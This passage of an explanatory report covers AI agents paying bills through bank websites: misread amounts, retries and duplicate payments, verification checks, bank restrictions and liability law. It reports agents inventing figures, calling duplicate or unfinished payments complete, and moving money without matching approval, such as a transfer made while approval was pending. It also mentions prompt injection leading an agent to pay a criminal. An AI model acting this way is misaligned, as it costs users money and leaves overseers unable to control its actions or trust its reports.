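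A credit card page might also show several amounts, such as a statement balance of €640.00, a minimum payment of €25.00 and a current balance of €710.00 that includes purchases made since the statement. If the user says "Pay my credit card bill" and the agent pays only the minimum, the user will avoid a late fee, but the remaining €615.00 of the statement balance may start to incur interest. The user probably means the statement balance, but the agent should check with the user, because some people pay only the minimum on purpose.

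*OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers and phones, lists choosing a neighbouring cell as a typical failure of agents that use only screenshots. Tambi and colleagues built their example question around this risk. The question asked for a total without the railroad account, so the answer was in the "Subtotal" row, but an agent could plausibly choose the larger figure in the "Total" row by mistake. To avoid such errors, an agent should record each amount with its row, column and label.

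An agent can also read every visible amount correctly but miss those further down the page. Feng and colleagues asked agents to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. None of the 19 agents found the correct total, 3,118.98, and every total they gave was too low. The researchers infer that the agents stopped before reaching the end of the list. An agent adding up a month of transactions on a bank's website could make the same mistake if the page loads older transactions only when the user scrolls down.

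Finally, an amount may change after the agent reads it. A slow page may briefly show "€0.00" before the real balance arrives, and *RealGUINoise* lists delayed rendering among the disturbances that can make an agent's latest observation out of date. Fees and exchange rates can also change the total. If the tenant pays the €1,250.00 rent from an account in pounds, the first screen may estimate the cost at £1,075.00, at a rate of £0.86 per euro. By the review page, the rate may be £0.872 and the bank may have added a £3 fee, for a total of £1,093.00. An agent that reports the first figure will have read it correctly, but the tenant will pay £18 more than expected.

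### Fields that change what the agent types

Some payment forms have an amount field that fills from the right, like the display on a card terminal. The field treats the last two digits as cents and moves the decimal point as more digits are entered.

| Keys typed | The field shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.12 |
| 125 | 1.25 |
| 1250 | 12.50 |
| 125000 | 1,250.00 |

An agent that types "1250" in this field to pay €1,250 in rent will enter €12.50. Typing "1250.00" usually works, because the field ignores the decimal point and keeps all six digits. But if the agent learns to type "125000" and does the same in an ordinary field, it will enter €125,000.00. The right keystrokes depend on the field, so the agent has to check the amount shown after typing.

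The field may also already contain a value, such as "0". If the agent clicks in front of the "0" and types "1250", the field will contain "12500", and the amount becomes €12,500.00. Selecting the old contents first avoids this. Other forms have separate boxes for euros and cents, or expect German format and might reject "1,250.00" or keep only part of it. Some fields reformat the number only when the cursor leaves them, so an agent that checks before then will see the amount as typed, not as the form will submit it.

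Text can also be garbled, lost or misplaced when an agent enters it. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), which tested agents in Windows programs, a Chinese keyboard setting sometimes intercepted the simulated keystrokes and corrupted the text. In another case, an agent tried to move data from a spreadsheet to a document but pasted it back into the spreadsheet because the switch between programs had failed. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes an agent that opened a form for writing a post and typed the text without first selecting the text field. It saw that the field was still empty, then made the same mistake again. On a payment form, the same mistake could make the rent amount disappear, which is fairly harmless, or put it in the reference field.

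Agents sometimes enter figures they haven't read anywhere. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports that GPT-5.5, asked to summarise a project document in an email, made up a work plan and a deadline without opening the document. Tambi and colleagues found 36 attempts in which Grok 4.7 gave a number before reading any page. One of its answers was 1234.56. If a landlord's invoice fails to load, a banking agent might fill in a plausible rent. Requiring the agent to record the page and the exact characters each amount came from makes invented figures easier to detect.

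### How small error rates add up

The earlier calculation for the steps of a task also applies to the fields of a payment. If an agent gets each of eight fields wrong 0.5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.995<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3.9%.

Over twelve monthly payments, or 96 fields, the chance of at least one error rises to about 38%. Not every error would send money to the wrong place, since a mistake in the payment reference is usually harmless. But at the 1.41% error rate for numbers that He and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent reading eight numbers would get at least one wrong about 11% of the time.

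In practice, errors are often related. A shrunken screenshot makes every number on the page harder to read, and an agent that assumes the wrong number format will apply it to every amount. If all eight errors always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 0.5%. However the errors are related, that chance can't exceed 8 × 0.5% = 4%, so assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

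However, rereading is much less reliable than the independence assumption implies. If an agent misreads an amount 0.5% of the time and its readings are independent, it will misread the same amount twice only once in 40,000 cases. Tambi and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat their mistakes. In 72 combinations of agent and question, all three attempts produced the same wrong number. Different models also made the same mistakes, and 62% of the wrong numbers were also given by at least one other agent. On 20 of the 70 questions, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote among the ten agents would have failed too.

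An early error can also affect later steps. *When Tables Go Crazy* (2026), a test of models on French financial documents, found that accuracy dropped to about 50% when models had to build on their own previous answers, and larger models did no better. An agent that misreads the balance may therefore miscalculate what is left after the rent, then reject a correct figure on the next page because it doesn't match its own.

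Lonkar points out that finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that an agent's error rate is zero. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 0.5% of amounts wrong, a bank would have to check 598 independent examples without finding an error. The examples would also need to resemble what customers see, including both number formats, small screens and fields that fill from the right.

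## Checking a payment before and after it is sent

An agent, or the software around it, can check a payment at five points. The first four are while the payment is a draft, when a mistake can be fixed without harm. The last is after "Confirm" is clicked, when a check can only limit the damage.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the amount from the page text and from the screenshot | A misread digit, or an old copy of a number hidden in the page | A wrong amount that appears in both |
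| Convert it using the page's number format | "1.250" taken as 1.25 | A misread digit |
| Read back the field after typing | A field that turned "1250" into €12.50 | An amount that was wrong before the agent typed it |
| Compare the review page with the user's instruction | A wrong amount, payee, date or fee | A mistake in the instruction |
| Look for the payment in the account history | A payment that never went out, or went out twice | A payment the bank hasn't listed yet |

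Reading both the text and the image matters most when the agent takes the amount from a page, such as an online invoice. If the text contains 1,250.00 and the model reads 1,260.00 from the screenshot, the agent should stop, because either figure could be wrong. A scanned invoice has no text to compare, but the agent may be able to check the amount against the other figures on it. If the landlord lists €1,100.00 for rent and €150.00 for heating, the total has to be €1,250.00.

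The other amounts on the page usually show which number format it uses. If they don't, the agent should ask the tenant instead of guessing.

After typing the amount, the agent should leave the field so that the page can reformat the number, then use software to compare the field's value with the amount the agent meant to type. This catches a number changed by the reformatting, as well as an amount typed into the reference field by mistake. It doesn't catch a misread invoice, because the field will match the wrong amount that the agent meant to type.

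Comparing the review page with the tenant's original instruction is the most valuable check because it covers every step in between. The check is weaker if the tenant only said "Pay the latest invoice", which contains no amount. It also can't catch the error if the tenant typed €1,520.00 by mistake in the original instruction.

### Why a second reading adds little

A model that misreads an amount may make the same mistake when it reads the amount again, so two matching readings don't prove that the amount is correct. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-checking with six open models that answered questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. When they answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the error or made a compatible one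 in 79.0% of cases.

The agent in the earlier example misreads 0.5% of amounts. If it repeated its errors that often, a second reading would leave about one undetected error in 250 amounts, rather than one in 40,000. The real rate of repeated errors may be much lower, because most of the models were small and medical images are harder to read than a bank's website. But whatever made a digit hard to read the first time is usually still there the second time.

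Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, explain the problem mathematically, using models that read charts. Let *e* be a consistent reading error and φ a change to the data with a known effect on the correct answer *a*. The error stays hidden if

*e*(φ(*a*)) = φ(*e*(*a*)).

Redrawing the chart in another style doesn't change the correct answer, so φ is the identity and the check misses any error the model makes on both versions. Changing the data works better. If the model reads every number *a* as α*a* + β, multiplying the data by a known factor reveals a nonzero β, and adding a known amount reveals an α other than 1, so the check needs both changes.

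An agent can't edit a bank's figures, but it can run a similar test by comparing the payment amount with the fall in the balance. This exposes an error that adds €10 to every figure, because the €10 cancels out when the agent subtracts the balances but remains in the payment amount. It doesn't expose an error that multiplies every figure by the same number. Suppose a form has turned "1250" into €12.50, and the agent's software ignores decimal points. The software reads the payment as 1250 and the balance as falling from 341022 to 339772, which is also a difference of 1250. Both figures match an instruction to pay "€1,250", although the landlord received only €12.50.

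A different model is a better second reader than the same one. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) reports that when several vision models read the same image, their correct readings converge and their errors diverge. But different models often share mistakes, as the test on scanned Treasury records showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while an amount can be misread in many ways, so the multiple-choice results overstate how often models would make the same mistake on a payment. Where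 the page's text is available, checking the amount against it is still better than using any second model.

### Check digits in account numbers

Unlike amounts, international bank account numbers (IBANs) include two check digits, which software can use to check for misreadings without contacting the bank. If the landlord's IBAN is DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, for example, the check digits are 89.

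1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 3704 0044 0532 0130 00DE 89.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. D becomes 13 and E becomes 14, so the result is 370400440532013000131489.
3. Divide by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1, as this one does.

If the agent misreads "0532" as "0582", the remainder is 76 and the software rejects the number. The test catches every single-digit error. Such an error changes the long number by *d* × 10<sup>*k*</sup>, where *d* is a nonzero integer from −9 to 9. Since 97 is a prime that divides neither *d* nor 10, the remainder must change. The test also catches swaps of two different neighbouring digits, for the same reason. The current IBAN standard (ISO, 2020) includes a worked example.

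An account number with several errors still passes the check-digit test about one time in 97. The test also accepts any real account number, including a stranger's, so the agent needs the payee-name check and the tenant's saved details as well.

No such test exists for an amount. €1,250.00, €1,260.00 and €12,500.00 are all valid, and nothing in the digits shows which one the tenant wanted. A €2,000 spending limit would stop the €12,500.00 payment but not the €10 error. Only a comparison with the instruction, or with the invoice it refers to, can reveal that error.

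### Whether agents notice what their last action changed

A read-back is only useful if the agent can tell what is now on the screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 2,013 examples from recordings of office work on Linux computers.

In one task, the models had to put three shuffled screenshots from the same recording in order. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, at 65.1%, while random guessing among the six possible orders would score about 17%. The screenshots were seconds or minutes of work apart, so the models had to reconstruct a longer sequence of events, and the score doesn't show how often they notice a single change.

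In another task, which is closer to a read-back, the models saw the screen just before and just after a single action and had to work out what the action was. They were good at recognising clicks, with a best score of 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at recognising that someone had typed text, scoring 0.95, but it recovered the exact text in only 66.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the exact text most often, in 84.4% of cases.

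An agent has an easier task because it can compare the field with what it tried to type. The scoring also penalized spacing errors, which wouldn't matter in an amount. Still, a model may detect that the amount field has changed but misread the new amount, which is a good reason to have software read the amount back.

Some changes barely appear on the screen. Pillai and colleagues give the example of a saved file that differs from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar. A draft payment and a submitted one could look as similar.

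Developers have built several automatic checks for agents' actions. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) has a model compare screenshots from before and after each action, with an enlarged view of the area around the click, and instructs it never to assume success without clear evidence. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) marks the changed regions with red boxes and describes the changes in writing, then asks a model whether the action worked. The model must treat the description as true, so it would not catch a misread amount there.

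*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) adds a watcher that runs checks while the agent is reasoning, just before it acts and after it has acted. One check is whether the last action had a visible effect. That would catch a button that did nothing, but it would not catch the agent entering €12.50 instead of €1,250.00, because either amount would visibly change the amount field. A payment needs a stricter check that the field contains exactly the intended amount.

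### When the outcome is unclear

Suppose the landlord is on the tenant's list of trusted payees, so the bank asks for no code. The agent clicks "Confirm", the page loads for a minute, and then the error "The request timed out" appears. The payment may never have reached the bank, may still be processing, or may be complete but missing from the transaction list. Clicking again could pay the landlord twice, while doing nothing could leave the rent unpaid.

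The account balance can help show whether the right amount was sent. The account held €3,410.22 before the €1,250.00 payment, so it should hold €2,160.22 afterwards. But if a card payment of €43.50 is also going through, the balance could be €2,116.72 even though the right amount was sent.

| Balance after the error | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| €2,160.22 | The rent went out once |
| €2,116.72 | The rent and the card payment went out |
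| €3,366.72 | Only the card payment has reached the balance |
| €3,410.22 | The bank hasn't deducted either payment yet |
| €910.22 | The rent went out twice |

In the third and fourth cases, the rent could still be pending. The agent also has to compare the same kind of balance before and after the payment. If it notes the current balance before (€3,410.22) and the available balance after (€2,116.72), the difference is €1,293.50, which makes a correct payment look wrong.

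The payment reference is more specific. If the agent entered "Rent December 2026" and the history shows that reference with the right payee and amount, the payment went through. The reference must differ each month, because "Rent" alone would also match November's payment. If the reference is missing from the history, the agent still can't conclude that the payment failed.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether nine models would repeat an action they had already requested. The agents used simulated billing, email and other services through structured requests rather than web pages. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing, and sent it again before the original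 took effect. GPT-6 Astra did this least often, in 25% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 did it in 68%.

Li also proves that checking can't fully solve the problem. In one case the payment never goes through, and in another it goes through tomorrow. The agent sees the same thing in both cases until tomorrow, so if it would pay again today in the first, it would also do so in the second, and the landlord would get €2,500.00.

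Waiting before checking a payment works if the bank guarantees a maximum processing time. When requests took at most 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of Li's tests. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

The strongest models created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check. They repeated 13% of such actions, compared with about 30% when a transaction list was available, because without a list they usually asked a person. An incomplete list can therefore make an agent overconfident. One safety program in the study made this worse for GPT-6 Sol by stating that it would check before any retry. The model then asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% for requests still in progress.

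### Request identifiers

Payment interfaces for software have a better safeguard against duplicate payments than checking. The program gives each payment a unique identifier, often called an idempotency key, and sends it with the request. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of making a second payment. Li's simulated billing service, which copies the rules of the payment company Stripe, also rejects a repeated identifier if the amount or another detail has changed.

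*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that teaching an agent to reflect and retry helps when its plan was wrong, but not when the action succeeded without the agent detecting it. An identifier makes retrying safe in both cases. Offering identifiers for every action in Li's tests lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier while a request was still in progress caused a duplicate. The duplicates that did occur while a request was in progress came from agents that sent the first request without an identifier or changed it for the retry.

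Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) argue in *RetryBench* that a retry is justified only if the same valid identifier protects it or the agent has proof that the original attempt ended without any effect. Their analysis gives these results for the rent.

| What the agent does | Payment never happened | Payment still in progress | Payment complete but not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the same identifier | Pays once | Pays once | Pays once |
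| Retries with a new identifier or none | Pays once | Pays twice | Pays twice |
| Waits or asks | Rent still unpaid | Pays once | Pays once |

A retry without protection against a duplicate payment can still turn out well by luck, so Liu and colleagues score the decision separately from the outcome. They also found that wording can mislead a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right identifier in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called a second, invalid identifier an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. Services keep identifiers for a limited time, which was 24 hours in this test. After that, an old identifier no longer protects against a duplicate.

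A browser agent generally can't use any of this. A bank's web form may contain a hidden one-time value that makes a second click harmless, but the agent can't reliably tell whether it does. If the agent opens a new form, it gets a new value, and the bank processes a second rent payment as an ordinary one. The payment reference doesn't prevent this, because several payments can have the same reference. Dynamic linking doesn't prevent it either, because the second payment would get its own valid code for the same amount and payee.

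After a timeout on "Confirm", an agent should therefore take these steps:

1. Leave the button alone, and don't reload the page if that could submit the form again.
2. Open the account history in a new tab and look for the payee, the amount and the reference, including among pending payments.
3. If the payment isn't there, tell the tenant that it may or may not have gone out.
4. Pay again only after the bank has confirmed that the first order failed or doesn't exist, and the tenant has approved the new payment.

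If the bank requires a code and the tenant hasn't entered one, the payment can't have gone out. The tenant should then ignore any code from the first attempt and approve only one payment.

This procedure may make the rent a day late. A duplicate payment is usually worse, even if the landlord returns the money, because the tenant would have only €910.22 left for other bills until then. Developers should also switch off automatic retries for payments. In Li's tests, software that silently repeated failed requests cut the share of tasks with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. Telling the agent to perform every action exactly once also helps. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases that a check could have resolved.

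The tenant can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

### Correct totals, wrong payments

A payment can be wrong even when the balance adds up. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as paying off loans, refunding fees and releasing reserves. Half of the tasks were a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated employee answered questions, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions. Four models attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total. The table gives the share of attempts that met every requirement.

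| Model | Single assignment | With a simulated employee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 36.5% |

Success was also inconsistent. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 8 of the 25 single-assignment tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon had no task that it completed every time. These tasks are much harder than paying rent, often requiring dozens of steps and several documents. But the agents used the banks' systems through structured requests, so they couldn't misread a screenshot or click the wrong button. A browser agent could also make those mistakes.

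In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, allowing for what each had already received. Every attempt paid out exactly $40,000, but 15 of the 32 divided it wrongly. The agents had found a $275 debt owed to the partnership, which belonged to one partner, but left it out of the calculation. That partner received $165 too much, and the others received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. All 32 attempts would have passed a check of the total, so an agent that pays several bills at once needs to check each payee and amount against the instruction separately.

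In 27 of 32 attempts at another task, the agents subtracted processing fees from a customer's refunds and then charged the same fees again. Most of these attempts left the customer $344.20 short. Each posting looked reasonable on its own, and the error was visible only in the combined change in the balance.

Rupawalla also checked whether the agents had approval before they moved money. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which they took an action that needed approval, they had no matching approval at the time.

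| Model | Attempts without matching approval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 of 67 |

Five of Sol's cases were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, which is a fairly mild violation. In a more serious case, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650, then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800 and requested a new approval. It saw that the request was still pending and transferred the larger amount anyway. The approval arrived about three minutes later. The final records alone would show the right amount and a valid approval, so a check also has to compare the times of the transfer and the approval.

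Agents also reported unfinished work as done. In one attempt, Grok told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, when Grok had only asked a colleague to release it. A browser agent could make the same mistake by telling the tenant "Your rent is paid" as soon as it has clicked "Confirm". Until the history lists the payment as completed, the agent can accurately say only that the bank has received the order and the payment is pending.

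## What banks and AI companies allow, and who bears a mistaken payment

An agent can pay rent through a bank's website only if both its maker and the bank allow it. AI companies relaxed some of their limits on financial sites during 2026. But in October, several large American banks blocked outside agents, and some rewrote their terms so that customers bear the cost of an agent's mistakes.

### What AI companies allow

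OpenAI's rules have changed the most since it trained Operator to refuse bank transfers. Its current guidance is to ask the user for approval instead, so the approval prompt matters much more than it did in 2025. ChatGPT's cloud browser still couldn't sign in to websites in July 2026, but it could by late August.

Google's and Anthropic's browser agents are more restricted. If a tenant asked them to pay the rent, Google's would probably hand the payment page to the tenant, and Anthropic's would decline to pay.

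Google and Anthropic have also added tools that only read financial data. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* mentions a Google Gemini feature that analyses spending through Google Wallet and a similar tool that Anthropic launched in November.

Meta released its personal assistant, Muse, in September 2026, and it quickly became the agent that bankers complained about by name. Some companies connect to it officially. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the investor David Sacks gives the example of American Express, whose customers can grant, limit and revoke Muse's access. Without an official connection, customers can still give an agent their password. Meta is developing a protocol, Poppy, that would notify a company when a personal agent is acting for one of its customers.

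### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. It sets out principles in five areas: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the banks plan a further paper on how to apply them.

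The six banks want liability to fall on whoever introduces a risk or mistake. On that principle, a tenant who typed €1,520.00 by mistake would bear the loss, but the AI company would bear it if the agent misread a correct invoice. If the bank's amount field changed "1250" to €12.50 without a warning, the bank might have to share the cost.

Someone first has to establish where the mistake was made, and a bank's own records usually can't show that. They would show that someone logged in, entered €12,500.00 and clicked "Confirm". PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks therefore call for an auditable record that starts with what the customer asked the agent to do. If that record contained an instruction to pay €1,250.00, the tenant would not be to blame, and the dispute would be between the AI company and the bank.

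This is only a proposal. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes the banks describing the present situation as an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". The paper concerns payments from consumers to merchants, so a transfer to a private landlord may fall outside it.

InfoCom lists limits on agents' access to platforms among the risks that the six banks identified. Within weeks, one of them, Bank of America, was limiting agents' access to its customers' deposits, which seems inconsistent with the principle of choice. The bank could reply that the paper's objection covers only unjustified restrictions.

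### The October restrictions

Most of the banks' positions come from named executives or official statements. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) collects several of them, and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) adds Bank of America's.

| Institution | What it has said publicly |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Chief executive Jamie Dimon said on 13 October that outside agents may not act inside customer accounts |
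| Bank of America | It told CNBC on 14 October that it is limiting agents' access to deposits, and that a person should approve money leaving an account |
| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms |
| Charles Schwab | Chief executive Rick Wurster said on 16 October that the firm blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse |
| Morgan Stanley | A spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms |

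The more alarming claims come from unnamed sources. On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found agents inside customer accounts, that some seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centres. Reuters then cited two people familiar with the situation, but they confirmed only that major banks were blocking agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* attributes the claim about exceeded instructions to Axios alone. The report that Morgan Stanley decided to block agents also comes from Axios's sources.

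None of this shows widespread losses. IBTimes UK reports that Axios didn't give a number of affected accounts or identify a confirmed loss. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks usually detect and block such transactions, and that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. At Schwab, Wurster put the blocked attempts at only "tens and twenties" a week and, in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*, explained that few people use agents for their finances.

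The banks still have a good security argument. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. If the tenant's agent sends €12,500.00, the bank can't tell a misreading from a deliberate choice.

Banks also have a commercial motive for blocking outside agents. Agents could move idle money out of checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' money to where it earns more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*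 (2026). A ban on outside agents protects customers from some mistakes but also shields the bank from some competition, and the public record doesn't show how much each motive matters.

### Whether a shared password authorises everything

Under US law, the customer usually pays for an agent's mistakes, though there are important exceptions. Banks and some lawyers argue that a customer who gives an agent a password has authorised whatever the agent does, but that is not the legal reason the customer pays.

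Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer if they report it in time. The limit is typically $500 for debit cards, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

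If an American tenant asks an agent to pay the landlord $1,250 and it pays a stranger instead, the transfer seems to meet the definition, because the tenant didn't authorise it and gained nothing from it. But the regulation excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised to make transfers. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, in which case the consumer is "fully liable".

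The customer is therefore liable to the bank for a transfer they did not authorise. This affects any later claim against the AI company, because the customer can still argue that the agent broke its instructions.

The customer probably gains nothing by arguing that an AI model isn't a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. An unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person other than the consumer, so if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer, much as if they had mistyped the amount. If the AI company is the person, the rule about family members and co-workers applies to it.

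A customer who never shared a password has a better argument. In the rent example, the tenant logs in and then lets the agent work in the open browser window. It is unclear from the regulation's text whether "other means of access" covers that window, but the tenant could argue that they gave the agent nothing it could use to log in again.

Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin, a law firm that advises financial technology companies, calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Lande (2026), writing for another law firm, says agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, is more cautious than Goodwin and writes that the limit on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise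 Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that lawyers expect litigation.

### Fraud, hacking and notice to the bank

The claim that a shared password authorises every transfer is weakest when a criminal makes the transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a consumer who is tricked into revealing a login to a fraudster has not "furnished" it. It also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer shared account details with a company and a hacker stole them from that company to move money. The CFPB's examples are merchants, lenders and employers, but an AI company that stores banking passwords seems to be in the same position.

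| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent paid the wrong person or amount | The customer bears the loss |
| The agent paid again after the customer told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Unauthorised |
| A fraudster posing as an AI company obtained the password | Unauthorised |
| A hacker stole the password from the AI company and moved the money | Unauthorised |
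| Text on a web page led the agent to pay a criminal | Open to dispute |

Prompt injection is hard to classify because the criminal never obtains the password. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent then exceeded its authority. The customer can argue that the criminal initiated the transfer by deceiving the agent, and that the law should treat this the same as deceiving the customer into revealing a password. The CFPB's examples all involve someone who gained access to the account or the device, so they support the customer's argument only by analogy.

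After a customer reports an error, the bank must investigate promptly, without waiting for the customer to send more information. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card (the CFPB's example), doesn't increase the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. But these protections are of limited use after an ordinary mistake by an agent, because the bank may find that the customer gave the agent access.

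Other kinds of payment have different rules. According to Goodwin, a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent that exceeded its instructions may still have such authority. The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that they didn't accept, and the merchant usually bears the cost. A customer is generally bound by a wire transfer, even one that nobody authorised, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

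### What the banks' new terms can change

Several banks' contracts make customers responsible for their use of agents. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, still allow agents, but at the customer's own risk. The bank treats every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor agents. Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof of this, and show it to the bank on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*.

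JPMorgan prohibits customers from giving outside services their login details, and those who do so anyway take on the risk. More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, quotes Dimon as saying, "There's a liability transfer." More and Realtid date JPMorgan's new agreement to 27 October, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027 for the clause that treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Citi changed its terms in November, and PNC and Citizens took similar positions. Citi holds customers responsible even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked.

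These terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies about an agent's ordinary mistakes, but they go further on hacking and proof. US law voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. So if a hacker steals a password from an AI company and empties the account, Citi's contract can't remove the protection that the CFPB describes. Wells Fargo's demand for proof has a similar weakness, because the regulation requires only that the customer notify the bank.

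Realtid relays a question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, about a customer who can prove they told their agent to stop, but whose agent continues. Under Regulation E, the answer depends on whether the customer also told the bank. Switching off the agent in its app isn't enough, since the bank can't see that. To cut off an agent's access, a customer should notify the bank in writing, change the password and end all open sessions.

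Fairness is another argument for protecting customers from the loss. Customers can't inspect an agent's software, and they seldom know how often it misreads amounts. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor quoted by Realtid, says that consumers approve goals, not every click. The AI company is better placed to prevent a misreading, and the bank is better placed to stop an unusual payment. If customers bear the whole loss, neither company has much financial reason to act. Banks can reply that they didn't choose the agent and have no contract with its maker.

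Goodwin regards only the dispute between the customer and the AI company as open. The outcome will depend on what the customer asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A tenant who keeps the original instruction and the approval prompt has useful evidence. If both show €1,250.00 and the bank received €12,500.00, the agent or its software clearly went wrong. If the prompt showed €12,500.00 and the tenant approved it, the AI company has a strong defence.

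### The same mistake under European law

The tenant in the running example pays in euros, so European rules are more likely to apply. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, counts a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen means of payment, and bears all of it if they were grossly negligent in failing to keep their login details safe.

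Under the directive, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment correctly, and its record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. This is a better starting point for the customer than the American exclusion. But the directive wasn't written with AI agents in mind, and who bears the loss depends on how the payment went wrong.

- **The tenant entered the code.** If the bank's message showed €12,500.00 and the tenant typed in the code, it is hard to argue that they didn't consent to that amount.
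- **The agent fetched the code.** The tenant can argue that they never agreed to the payment, but the bank can argue that giving an agent both the password and the text messages was grossly negligent.
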